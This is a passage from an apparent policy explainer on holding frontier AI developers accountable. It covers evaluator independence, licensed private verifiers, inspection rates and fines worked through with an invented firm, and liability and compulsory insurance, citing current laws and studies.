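- A checklist asks whether evaluation staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors.
- Evaluators often need at least 20 business days to assess a substantially new system.

Evaluators can publish a completed checklist with their findings, so readers can compare two evaluations without seeing either contract. Transluce has promised to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot.

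In September, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, evaluators would have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees, full editorial control, one-to-one conversations with staff, and funding that continues after an unflattering report. A company could redact text only for a limited time and only to protect interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security. OpenAI's agreement with Transluce is looser because OpenAI can also request redactions of "other non-public information."

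### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

The sharpest criticism of the Forum concerns its membership. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced links among the members and concluded that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that set up evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and focuses partly on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asked whether the public would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to evaluate oil companies if it had similar ties to them.

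Bak-Coleman's evidence shows that evaluators have connections, but not that these connections changed any of their findings. Donors who worry about catastrophe might prefer alarming reports, and one with shares in Anthropic might like a harsh report on OpenAI. A more likely effect than leniency is that evaluators with the same donors, training and friends overlook the same things. If so, hiring four of them adds less independent judgement than it seems to, and a company should include some evaluators from outside this network.

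People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied with a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, arguing that the standard's 19 pages are full of loopholes.

The clearest gap concerns job moves. The checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" a developer, not those who have just left a job there or hope to get one. Many scientific journals also ask about past years, and *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites, goes back 48 months. In METR's October assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, yet METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist's question.

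The criticism is right about the checklist but overstated about the standard. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts in general, and an ordinary reader would count job talks as one. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks was METR's own disclosures, so readers did learn of them. But a general duty relies on each evaluator's conscience, and a specific question is hard to answer falsely by accident. The Forum could close the gap by asking about the previous four years and any pending offers.

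Disclosing that an evaluator is discussing a job with the developer doesn't remove the conflict of interest. An evaluator hoping for a senior post there has much more to gain from the developer's approval than an organisation hoping to be invited back. Taking that person off the assessment would be better than telling readers about the conflict afterwards.

Bak-Coleman also observed that AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but does not expressly bar the developer's competitors from doing so. For example, Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor at OpenAI. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and Bak-Coleman acknowledged that no public evidence shows that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The wording does have this gap. The Forum's open letter is stricter, since it would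 exclude evaluators that any frontier company owns or governs, and the Forum could add that condition to AEF-1.

Two further criticisms are harder to answer with better wording. AEF-1 does not address donors' undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and no disclosure form can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator can list its donors and ask them to declare their holdings, but only someone with power over the developer can guarantee the evaluator's access or choose its successor.

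### Licensing private regulators

Governments could take the choice of terms away from developers without doing all the testing themselves. Under one proposal, they would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that certify developers against safety goals the government has set. It would work in five steps:

1. Legislators or an agency set the outcomes that developers must achieve, such as a ceiling on the risk of a major accident.
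2. Private organisations apply for a licence by showing how they would hold developers to those outcomes.
3. Each developer chooses a licensed IVO and pays it.
4. The IVO writes detailed technical rules, inspects the developer and certifies it if it complies.
5. The government checks how well each IVO's clients perform, and revokes the licences of IVOs that fail.

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, made an early proposal for "regulatory markets" in AI, in which developers would have to buy regulation from a licensed private regulator. They argued that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, while companies that regulate themselves are accountable to nobody. They thought private regulators could pay enough to hire experts, and that competition would reward those that found cheaper ways to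 achieve the same safety.

A cheaper method could change the invented firm's decision. The firm refuses to spend $1bn on a test that would save it $0.6bn of expected loss, but it would voluntarily pay for the same reduction in risk if an IVO found a way to achieve it for $0.5bn.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed a voluntary version in 2025. Developers that joined would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model, and government would authorise and oversee the certifying bodies. This could be easier to pass than a compulsory scheme because developers would benefit. But the protection would also reduce what a developer has to lose. If it cut the amount the invented firm has at stake from $40bn to $30bn, the firm's gain from skipping the test would rise from $0.4bn to $0.55bn.

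Both versions require the government to state outcomes and tell whether an IVO has achieved them. This is feasible for frequent failures, such as fraud committed with a chatbot, but much harder for catastrophes. Catastrophes are so rare that an IVO's record would be weak evidence of how well it prevents them, so the government would have to judge its methods as well as its results.

### The risk that IVOs sell leniency

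Independent verification organizations (IVOs) that compete for developers' business may do so by being easy to satisfy, as vehicle inspectors did in New York and Chile. The risk would be especially high in the frontier AI market, which has so few customers that losing one could ruin an IVO.

The threat of losing its licence may not stop an IVO from being lenient. Certifying the invented firm without the test would save the firm $0.4bn, and it could pass nearly all of that to the IVO in higher fees. If the government had a 20% chance of discovering this and revoking the licence, the licence would have to be worth $2bn to the IVO to ensure that it refused, which is more than most testing organisations could ever earn.

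One way to fix this is for the government to revoke the developer's certificate along with the IVO's licence. The deal would stop being worthwhile once the certificate and licence were together worth $2bn, and a certificate that a developer needs to sell its best model could easily be worth that much. Developers would then have a reason to prefer a strict IVO, because its licence would be more secure.

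The government could also appoint IVOs itself and pay them from a levy, as it could with auditors. This would remove some of the competition on which Hadfield and Clark's argument depends, but IVOs could still compete for licences and appointments, and the government could reward better methods when awarding them. The trade-off seems worthwhile, since competition for a developer's approval is the kind most likely to go wrong.

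Minimum testing rules would limit how lenient any IVO could be, and surprise re-checks by government staff would reveal which IVOs failed to meet the rules. The government would still need to hire technical experts for this, but fewer than it would without licensed private regulators.

Legislators have moved cautiously so far. In California, Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025 to give developers certified by private bodies some protection in lawsuits over harm. It did not become law that year, and the state enacted SB 53 instead. Connecticut's approach is a pilot, which can show whether different verifiers reach the same verdict on the same system but will reveal little about how lenient verifiers are unless they compete for paying clients.

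In Congress, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations. As of 4 December 2026 it was not law, and its revised text set no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Without such standards, a verifier would have no federally set outcome to certify.

Illinois has chosen a simpler requirement. Charnock and colleagues note that its SB 315 makes large frontier developers hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. This guarantees an audit, but because the developer must "retain" the auditor, the developer also chooses and pays them.

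### Judging an evaluation contract

The strictness of a contract should depend on how people will use the evaluation. Some terms are acceptable for a six-week pilot that helps a company improve its tests, but would be unacceptable if a regulator relied on the report to allow a release. The Transluce pilot shows how to apply six questions to published terms.

| Term | What to ask | Transluce's pilot at OpenAI |
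|---|---|---|
| Selection | Can the developer pick a lenient evaluator or reject a strict one? | Yes. OpenAI agreed to the assessor and must approve each embedded staff member |
| Pay | Who funds the evaluator, and would the money survive a harsh report? | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing and workspace. Donors' interests need a separate check |
| Access | Can the evaluator see what the company's own risk staff see, for long enough? | No. It has six weeks, and OpenAI decides on requests for more, but Transluce will publish refusals |
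| Right to publish | Can the company change or suppress conclusions? | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Job moves | Must staff disclose past jobs and current offers, and wait before switching sides? | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts, and its protocols for assessors include cooling-off periods. Their length and scope matter |
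| Auditing the auditor | Can someone independent repeat part of the work and penalise a poor job? | OpenAI's safety committee receives the full report, but the announced terms name no outside body to re-check it |

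## Setting inspection rates and penalties

An honest evaluation report deters developers only if they lose something when the findings are bad. A firm tempted to break a rule will compare what it gains with what it expects to lose, which depends on the size of the fine and the chance that the regulator catches it.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a firm gains *G* by breaking a rule, and the regulator catches it with probability *q* and fines it *F*. Obeying is cheaper for the firm if

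*q* × *F* > *G*.

The hypothetical firm gains $0.4bn by skipping the $1bn test. To deter it, the fine must exceed $1.6bn if the chance of detection is 25%, $4bn if it is 10%, and $40bn if it is 1%. Since $40bn is everything the firm has to lose, no fine it could pay would deter it if the chance of detection were below 1%.

Inspectors usually miss some violations, so the detection rate is lower than the inspection rate. An agency that inspects half of all releases, and notices a skipped test half of the time, detects only 25% of skipped tests. Inspectors also wrongly accuse some honest firms. If an honest firm has a 5% chance of being wrongly accused, obeying the rule lowers the chance of a fine by 20 percentage points instead of 25, and the fine has to exceed $2bn to deter violations. An honest firm would then expect to lose about $100m to false accusations, so more accurate inspections would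 benefit careful developers as well as the public.

The fine can be smaller if the regulator also makes any firm it catches run the test. The firm then keeps the $0.4bn gain from skipping the test only if it isn't caught, so at a 25% chance of detection the fine needs to exceed $1.2bn. The order alone would not deter firms, because a firm that was caught would be no worse off than if it had complied.

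Relying on huge fines and very few inspections saves a government money but gives firms more reason to hide violations. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime and punishment seems to support this approach, because fines cost little to impose, while inspectors need salaries and expertise. But if the fine is $1.6bn and the detection rate is 25%, a firm that has skipped a required test would pay up to $200m to halve its chance of getting caught. If the fine doubles and the detection rate stays the same, it would pay up to $400m. Officials may also hesitate to impose a ruinous penalty. Gujarat's pollution regulator was reluctant to impose one on any but the worst polluters.

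### What regulators can fine today

The California Legislature's *SB 53* limits the penalty to $1m per violation, far below what the condition requires. The amount depends on severity. The penalty applies to the breaches described earlier and to failing to publish a required document or report an incident, but not to refusing to admit an inspector. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

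New York's RAISE Act covers similar conduct from 1 January 2027. It allows up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026). New York's limits had been $10m and $30m, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with*, and an analysis for the California State Assembly says legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10m. Even the old limits would not have been enough to deter the invented firm, since $30m is 7.5% of what it gains.

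The European Union can impose much larger fines. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, providers of general-purpose models face fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. Refusing to let the Commission evaluate a model can bring the same fine, so keeping inspectors out to avoid detection could be expensive. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers on 2 August 2026 and can also demand corrective measures.

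| Law | Maximum fine | In force | What it would take to exceed $1.6bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1m per violation | Since January 2026 | More than 1,600 violations |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | From 1 January 2027 | At least 535 violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 | Annual turnover above about $53bn |

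The Act's highest fines, €35m or 7% of turnover, apply to practices it bans outright (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*), which do not include skipping a safety test.

A cap based on turnover rises with a company's size, which may have little to do with what the company gains by cheating. A young developer with a dangerous model and $5bn of revenue would face at most $150m under the 3% rule, so the invented firm's $0.4bn gain would exceed the fine even if detection were certain. These figures are also maximums. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and take account of commitments a company has made under codes of practice, and the EU's Court of Justice can reduce, cancel or increase them.

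A fine set as a multiple of the gain would be a better match. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) mentions that China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. If a regulator fined developers five times what they gained by cheating, any detection rate above 20% would deter them, however large the gain. The regulator would have to estimate the gain, which is hard when much of it comes from reaching the market a few weeks early.

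Better detection cannot make up for a maximum fine this low. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). If that unit caught every violation, the invented firm would pay $1m for the first skipped test and still be $399m ahead. Customers may also leave and injured people may sue, but the resulting losses would have to provide nearly all of the deterrence.

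New York's law allows a fine of $1,000 a day for a developer that fails to file a statement of who owns it, as Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The amount is tiny, but a daily fine keeps growing until the developer complies, so a much larger one could suit continuing failures, such as running internal agents without the promised monitoring.

### When the inspector has incentives too

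The chance of detection, which is fixed in the deterrence condition, depends on where inspectors decide to spend their time, and they gain little from visiting firms that obey the rules. Game theorists study this problem as the inspection game.

Suppose that inspecting the invented firm costs an agency $5m, that an inspection always reveals a skipped test, and that a catch is worth $50m to the agency in reputation and future funding. The fine is $1.6bn and goes to the treasury. Compared with a firm that obeys and an agency that stays at home, the two sides gain or lose these amounts:

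| | Agency inspects | Agency does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm runs the test** | Firm $0; agency −$5m | Firm $0; agency $0 |
| **Firm skips the test** | Firm −$1.2bn; agency +$45m | Firm +$0.4bn; agency $0 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the firm always ran the test, the agency would stop inspecting to save money, and the firm would then start skipping the test. The agency would resume inspections, and the firm would go back to obeying. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, at rates that leave the other side indifferent:

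- The firm is indifferent when the inspection rate is *G*/*F*, which is 0.4/1.6, or 25%.
- The agency is indifferent when the violation rate equals the cost of an inspection divided by the agency's gain from a catch, which is 5/50, or 10%.

The fine appears only in the first formula. If legislators double it to $3.2bn, the inspection rate falls to 12.5% and the firm still skips one test in ten. The larger fine saves the agency money but doesn't make anyone safer. The political scientist George Tsebelis drew attention to this counterintuitive result in 1989.

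The violation rate falls when inspections cost less or when the agency gains more from a catch. If developers had to keep standard test logs that cut the cost of an inspection to $1m, the rate would fall to 2%. If the agency instead valued a catch at $2bn, the full public gain when the firm runs the test, the rate would fall to 0.25%. The 10% rate therefore reflects a second principal-agent problem, between the public and its inspectors. Letting the agency keep the fines would also raise its gain from a catch, but it would give inspectors a reason to report violations that had not happened.

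SB 53's $1m limit on fines changes the outcome of the game when a firm gains more than that by skipping a test. The firm then skips the test every time, and an agency with these incentives inspects every time and catches it. The state collects the fine, but the inspections don't make the public any safer.

Laboratory evidence supports only half of the theory's prediction about fines. In 2009, Heiko Rauhut and Marcel Junker reported two experiments in which people played offenders and inspectors. Heavier punishment led inspectors to inspect less, as the theory predicts, but it also reduced offending, where the theory predicts no change. They attributed the difference to limits on people's strategic reasoning. A developer with lawyers and a compliance department may reason further than a laboratory volunteer, so a regulator should be cautious about relying on heavier fines to reduce offending.

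### Committing to an inspection rate

An agency can avoid this result by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. With a $1.6bn fine, a guaranteed rate of 26% makes skipping the test unprofitable, so the firm always runs it. The agency inspects almost exactly as often as before, but the violation rate falls from 10% to zero. Higher fines also become useful again, because doubling the fine lets the agency cut its inspection rate to 13% and still deter every violation.

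Das and colleagues analysed a more general version for welfare claims, loans and similar cases in which people may misreport their circumstances. The auditor commits to a probability of checking each kind of claim, and claimants then choose, from the responses that serve their own interests, the one that is worst for the auditor. They proved that an auditor who can commit in this way is never worse off with larger penalties or cheaper audits.

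An agency that plans for the worst response would choose 26% rather than 25%, because at exactly 25% the firm is indifferent and might skip the test. Any rate even slightly above 25% works, so no single rate is best. An agency that isn't sure what the firm gains by cheating should leave a wider margin.

The model also gives a reason to inspect most often where cheating is most profitable. With a fixed $1.6bn fine, a release on which the firm would gain $0.8bn by skipping the test needs an inspection rate above 50%, while one with a gain of $0.2bn needs only a little over 12.5%. A uniform 26% rate would waste inspections on the second and fail to deter cheating on the first. Under some further assumptions, Das and colleagues also found no advantage in adjusting audit rates after seeing everyone's claims. That result transfers less well to AI, because they assumed so many claimants that no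 individual affects the total, and there are only a handful of frontier developers.

The commitment is hard to keep because a successful programme can look wasteful. The agency spends money every year inspecting firms that have done nothing wrong, which gives a finance ministry a reason to cut its budget. A statute could fix a minimum number of inspections and protect the money for them. The agency could also choose which releases to inspect by public lottery, keep the result of each draw sealed until the developer says it has finished testing, and then publish how many inspections it carried out. Legislators have good reason to watch that figure, because developers would see at once if the agency had begun to cut back.

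### Doubling inspections in Gujarat

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports a field experiment in Gujarat that tested what happens when a regulator inspects more often. The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator, which also took part in their audit experiment, but changed the government's own inspections instead of the private audits.

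J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* studied 960 highly polluting plants in three districts. The researchers randomly assigned 481 to extra inspections and left 479 under the usual system. Each plant in the first group was certain to get a visit in the first quarter of the year and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, for an average of about three visits a year. Teams of an engineer and a scientist made the visits. The regulator could not choose which plants in the group received the extra visits.

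The inspection rate more than doubled, but compliance with the pollution limits rose only slightly. The extra inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose itself, and Duflo and colleagues suspected that poor targeting explained the weak effect. The result fits the deterrence condition. The regulator seldom punished moderate violations severely, so a second or third visit gave most plants little more to fear.

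To separate the number of inspections from the choice of targets, researchers modeled a regulator that receives a rough signal of each plant's pollution and tries to reduce pollution as much as possible. They estimated that when the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half of the plants received fewer than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, inspections assigned by the regulator reduced pollution three times more than the same number assigned at random. The regulator's information was still poor, and better monitoring would have lowered emissions further.

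The threefold figure comes from the model, not directly from the experiment, and it depends on the regulator wanting to find the worst polluters. An inspector who wanted to avoid conflict, or hoped for a future job at one of the plants, could use the same discretion to avoid inspecting the worst polluters. Still, the study is a serious warning against replacing an experienced inspector's judgement with random selection.

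An AI regulator could combine commitment with discretion by guaranteeing every release at least a 26% chance of inspection and letting its staff use the remaining inspections wherever a whistleblower's report, an odd test result or a rushed schedule makes them suspicious. The guarantee deters developers that look safe on paper, and the discretionary inspections catch cases that a lottery would probably miss. Neither achieves much unless violations lead to serious penalties, and the Gujarat results suggest that a regulator with small fines should raise them before hiring more inspectors.

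### How a weak safety minimum can backfire

A regulator also has to decide which company must meet a rule and how strict to make it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator first announces minimum safety levels. The developer then chooses how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

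In the simplest version, revenue equals the final safety level and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. A weak minimum on the specialist alone then lowers safety as follows:

1. Without any rule, the specialist adds 0.25, because beyond that point the cost of a little more safety exceeds its half of the extra revenue.
2. The developer makes the same calculation and also adds 0.25. The product reaches 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.
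3. The regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below its current level. The developer realises that it can add nothing and leave the specialist to do all the work.
4. The specialist pays 0.2401 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245. That tiny profit is better than leaving the market, so it complies.
5. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost, which beats 0.1875. The product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

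Without the rule, a developer that added nothing would have ended up with a product at 0.25 and earned only 0.125. The minimum protects it from that result. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 on the specialist alone has this effect, and one near the bottom of the range does much more damage than 0.49:

| Rule | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
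|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist must reach 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A safety minimum at or above the unregulated level cannot lower safety, as long as the companies stay in the market. But a strict minimum on the specialist alone takes away all its profit, because the developer does only enough to keep the specialist in the market. The last rule in the table doubles safety and leaves both companies better off than with no rule.

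The two companies could not reach that outcome by agreement. If the developer built in 0.5 and trusted the specialist to raise the product to 1, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75 (0.3125 instead of 0.25), leaving the developer with 0.125. Expecting this, the developer would not invest that much. A rule that binds both companies removes the specialist's temptation to stop early, which gives both an honest commercial reason to ask for regulation.

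The equal split keeps the arithmetic simple, but in the example Laufer and colleagues worked through, the companies negotiate their shares after hearing the rule. The 0.49 minimum still lowers safety to 0.49, the developer takes about 88% of the revenue and the specialist only breaks even. They also simulated 49,686 games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and again found that a weak rule could backfire when it fell mainly on the specialist. In another example, with three specialists, a minimum for the specialists alone lowered safety in two of the three markets. Adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

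The result depends on the assumptions that safety work by one company can replace work by the other, that the developer moves first, and that both share the revenue. Each further improvement in safety is also assumed to cost more than the last, so splitting the work is cheaper than leaving it to one company. The companies invest in safety without a rule because customers pay for it, so the model suits everyday errors better than catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model did not produce backfiring, so a legislator should check for the effect rather than assume it always occurs.

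The danger is greatest for rules that cover only the businesses using a model and require slightly less safety than those businesses already provide. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't fit that pattern because they put their main duties on developers. Laufer and colleagues also assume that everyone complies. If nobody enforced the 0.49 minimum, the developer could not count on the specialist to make up the difference, and safety would stay at 0.5.

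## Using liability and insurance

A regulator that sets minimum standards has to know which precautions to demand. Liability leaves that choice to the company and makes it pay for any harm that results. If the invented firm had to pay for the whole $200bn accident, and could afford to, the $1bn test would cut its expected bill from $4bn to $1bn, so it would run the test without being told to.

Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, whereas under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than a reasonable company would have. A court that weighed costs against benefits would find a company negligent for skipping the test, because the test costs $1bn and prevents $3bn of expected harm. Either rule would therefore give a company that could pay the damages enough reason to run the test. But negligence requires victims to prove what the company did and what else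 it could have done, and the company holds most of that evidence.

### When to prefer liability to regulation

In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell set out four questions for choosing between liability and safety regulation. They give different answers for everyday AI errors and for catastrophes:

| Shavell's question | Everyday AI errors | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company know more than the government about the risk? If so, prefer liability | Yes | Yes, though neither may know much |
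| Could the company pay for all the harm? If not, prefer regulation | Usually | No |
| Might the company escape a lawsuit? If so, prefer regulation | Sometimes, when losses are small or hard to trace | Possibly, if many people and models played a part |
| Which costs less to run? Usually liability, since courts act only after harm | Liability | Either cost is small beside the harm |

Shavell concluded that the best policy often combines liability with safety regulation. For AI, the case for relying on liability alone is weakest for the most severe harms.

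### The judgment-proof problem

The hypothetical firm would already lose all of its $40bn in an accident. Making it liable for the full $200bn doesn't give it more reason to run the test, because a court can't collect the other $160bn from what economists call a judgment-proof firm. The test would still cost the firm $1bn and reduce its expected losses by $0.6bn.

A negligence rule comes slightly closer to working. If the firm could lose its assets only through a court's judgment, running the test would eliminate the risk of losing them and save the firm $0.8bn. The test would then be worthwhile if the firm had $50bn at stake, compared with about $67bn under strict liability, but it has only $40bn.

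Real developers may be richer than this. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131bn on hand in October. A firm with that much to lose would run the test, though it still couldn't pay for all the damage from the accident. However, Anthropic had also committed to spend roughly $800bn on computing power, and if it went bankrupt, its suppliers would compete with victims for whatever was left.

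There is good evidence from other industries that limited assets make firms less careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites two studies of environmental risks. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability for long-term harm grew, apparently because a small company can go bankrupt instead of paying. Judson Boomhower found that environmental outcomes improved after Texas made oil and gas producers post bonds. An AI developer could try to avoid liability in the same way by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets, so any financial requirement should apply to the whole corporate group.

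Limited assets also have an opposite effect. They make safety slightly cheaper for a firm, because a court cannot take money the firm has already spent on it. This effect is negligible for rare disasters, and in the invented example it is worth about $5m to the firm.

### Adding compulsory insurance

Suppose the law now requires the hypothetical firm to carry $100bn of insurance, which pays victims before the firm has to use its own assets. A fair premium equals the insurer's average payout, which is $2bn if the firm skips the test (2% of $100bn) and $0.5bn if it runs it. The accident would still exhaust the firm's own $40bn.

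| Invented firm's expected costs | Runs the test | Skips the test |
|---|---|---|
| Test | $1bn | $0 |
| Loss of its own assets | $0.2bn | $0.8bn |
| Premium if the insurer can see whether it tests | $0.5bn | $2bn |
| **Total if the insurer can see** | **$1.7bn** | **$2.8bn** |
| Premium if the insurer cannot see | $2bn | $2bn |
| **Total if the insurer cannot see** | **$3.2bn** | **$2.8bn** |

If the insurer can see whether the firm tests, testing saves the firm $1.1bn. If it can't, the firm saves $0.4bn by skipping the test, as it did without insurance. The insurer expects the firm to skip it and charges $2bn. Victims would still receive another $100bn after an accident, but insurance would not make an accident less likely.

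The firm would not buy this policy voluntarily. It loses its $40bn in an accident whether or not it is insured, so the policy benefits only other people. Trout therefore argues that insurance can correct the judgment-proof problem only if the law requires it.

The cover can be smaller than the harm. If the insurer can see whether the firm runs the test, about $27bn is enough, because the lower premium then offsets the $0.4bn that the firm would save by skipping it. But cover that pays from the first dollar weakens the incentive to prevent smaller accidents, because the insurer would pay for all of a $30bn accident that the firm would otherwise have paid for itself. A deductible, which leaves the firm to pay the first part of any claim, restores some of the incentive.

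Another option is to make the firm hold more assets. With $67bn at stake, the firm would run the test even if nobody could observe it. Trout reports that theorists disagree about whether it is better to require assets or insurance, but that assets may work better when a company mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance when it mainly controls the size of the harm. Large asset requirements would keep smaller developers out of the market, including careful ones.

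### Insurers compared with hired certifiers

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay published by AI Frontiers and the Institute for Law & AI, argues for compulsory insurance rather than IVOs because developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs that certify them. An insurer has its own capital at risk if it misjudges a developer.

In the invented example, a lenient IVO and the firm can share the $0.4bn the firm saves by skipping the test. An insurer, by contrast, would undercharge by $1.5bn if it offered the low premium without the test. The firm would save only $0.4bn, so it could not pay the insurer enough to agree.

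An insurer would also have a stronger reason to inspect than the agency in the inspection game. The agency valued catching a skipped test at $50m, whereas the insurer gains $1.5bn in extra premium for each one it discovers. If an inspection still costs $5m, the firm would skip about one test in 300, compared with one in ten under the agency.

This argument assumes that the insurer can pay. An insurer with $20bn of capital that sells $100bn of cover is judgment-proof too. It loses at most $20bn in an accident, so skipping the test adds only $0.3bn to its expected loss, and it can profit from a lenient deal after all. A government that relies on insurers must therefore supervise their finances. Most countries already do this for ordinary insurance, which is an advantage over creating a new profession of certifiers.

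Well-funded insurers can also be lenient. Trout's survey of the debate describes cases where they underpriced risks to gain market share, encouraged box-ticking or helped policyholders hide information. After a cyberattack, for example, lawyers often direct the investigation and discourage written reports that victims could use in court. If AI insurers helped policyholders hide information in this way, a regulator might learn less about accidents than it does now.

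### Trout's conditions and verdict

Insurance normally makes people less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. Trout gives a two-part account of when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect, so that insured companies cause less harm than they would without insurance.

Insurers can improve safety only if something is already making companies too careless. Causes include limited assets, races for market share, the hope of a government bailout, overconfident managers and safety research that mostly benefits competitors. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare, large accidents that injure outsiders, and least when the victims are customers, who already reward safer products to some extent.

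Insurers must also be able and willing to change what companies do. They can monitor companies, charge careful ones less, pay for research or refuse to cover dangerous practices. American car insurers, for instance, fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes. A few large insurers could agree to pay for this far more easily than millions of drivers could. An insurer of several AI developers would have a similar reason to fund safety research that no single developer wants to pay for.

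Trout concludes that insurance could do a lot to improve safety at frontier AI companies, but probably won't unless governments intervene. He recommends a narrow mandate covering only catastrophic risks, under which a few major developers would share one specialised insurer. Ideally this would be a mutual, which its policyholders own. He would forbid a developer to rely solely on a captive, an insurer it owns, because then nobody else's money would be at risk.

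A single insurer would not have to compete for customers by being lenient, a pressure that Barahona and colleagues found damaging in Chile's vehicle inspections. But developers would own the insurer that oversees them, and might agree to keep premiums and standards low. They would have less reason to do this if each had to pay a large share of the others' losses. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurance business, which did not fund the paper but could gain from a mandate. His verdict also rests more on theory than on data, because AI insurance has hardly any history.

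### Weil's punitive damages

After a catastrophe big enough to bankrupt an AI developer and its insurers, or to destroy the courts, nobody could collect compensation. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore argued in 2024 that courts should act on smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. They would order the developer to pay for the harm it caused, plus punitive damages reflecting the harm it risked that was too large to insure.

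Suppose that the invented firm's models can also cause smaller accidents costing $1bn each. The chance of one is 20% without the test and 5% with it. Under ordinary compensation, testing would save the firm a total of $0.75bn, which is still less than the test costs.

The uncollectable harm from the catastrophe is $160bn, so a firm that skips the test imposes $3.2bn of expected harm that it never pays for. Punitive damages of $16bn after each smaller accident would cost it the same amount on average, because 20% of $16bn is $3.2bn. The test would then save the firm about $3.15bn, ignoring the small chance that both accidents happen. The firm could afford the damages, since the smaller accident leaves its $40bn intact.

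American law makes this difficult. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil would drop. In 2003 the Supreme Court also indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The $16bn in this example would be sixteen times the compensation, but $9bn would still be enough to make the firm run the test.

The larger problem is that this approach works only if the smaller accidents share a cause with the catastrophe. A developer might prevent the smaller accidents with a patch that does nothing about the larger danger, or the catastrophe might come without warning. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. The Hugging Face attack is close to the kind of case Weil had in mind, because the known damage was far smaller than the damage that agents outside their developer's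 control might do.

### Can anyone price or cover the risk?

Insurers normally set premiums from records of past losses, and there are no records of AI catastrophes. But even an inaccurate premium can give a firm enough reason to test. The invented firm runs the test if doing so lowers its premium by more than $0.4bn, and the fair reduction is $1.5bn. An insurer could therefore underestimate the value of the test by 70% and the firm would still run it. If the insurer underestimated it tenfold, which is possible for an event nobody has seen, the reduction would be only $0.15bn and the firm would skip the test.

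A more immediate obstacle is the shortage of cover. OpenAI had secured up to $300m for new AI risks, according to people quoted in *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*, though another person said the figure was much lower. In the invented example, a firm with $300m of cover would save only $4.5m on its premium by running the test. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the insurance industry didn't yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. He was especially worried about one mistake causing many losses at once, which is likely when thousands of businesses use the same model.

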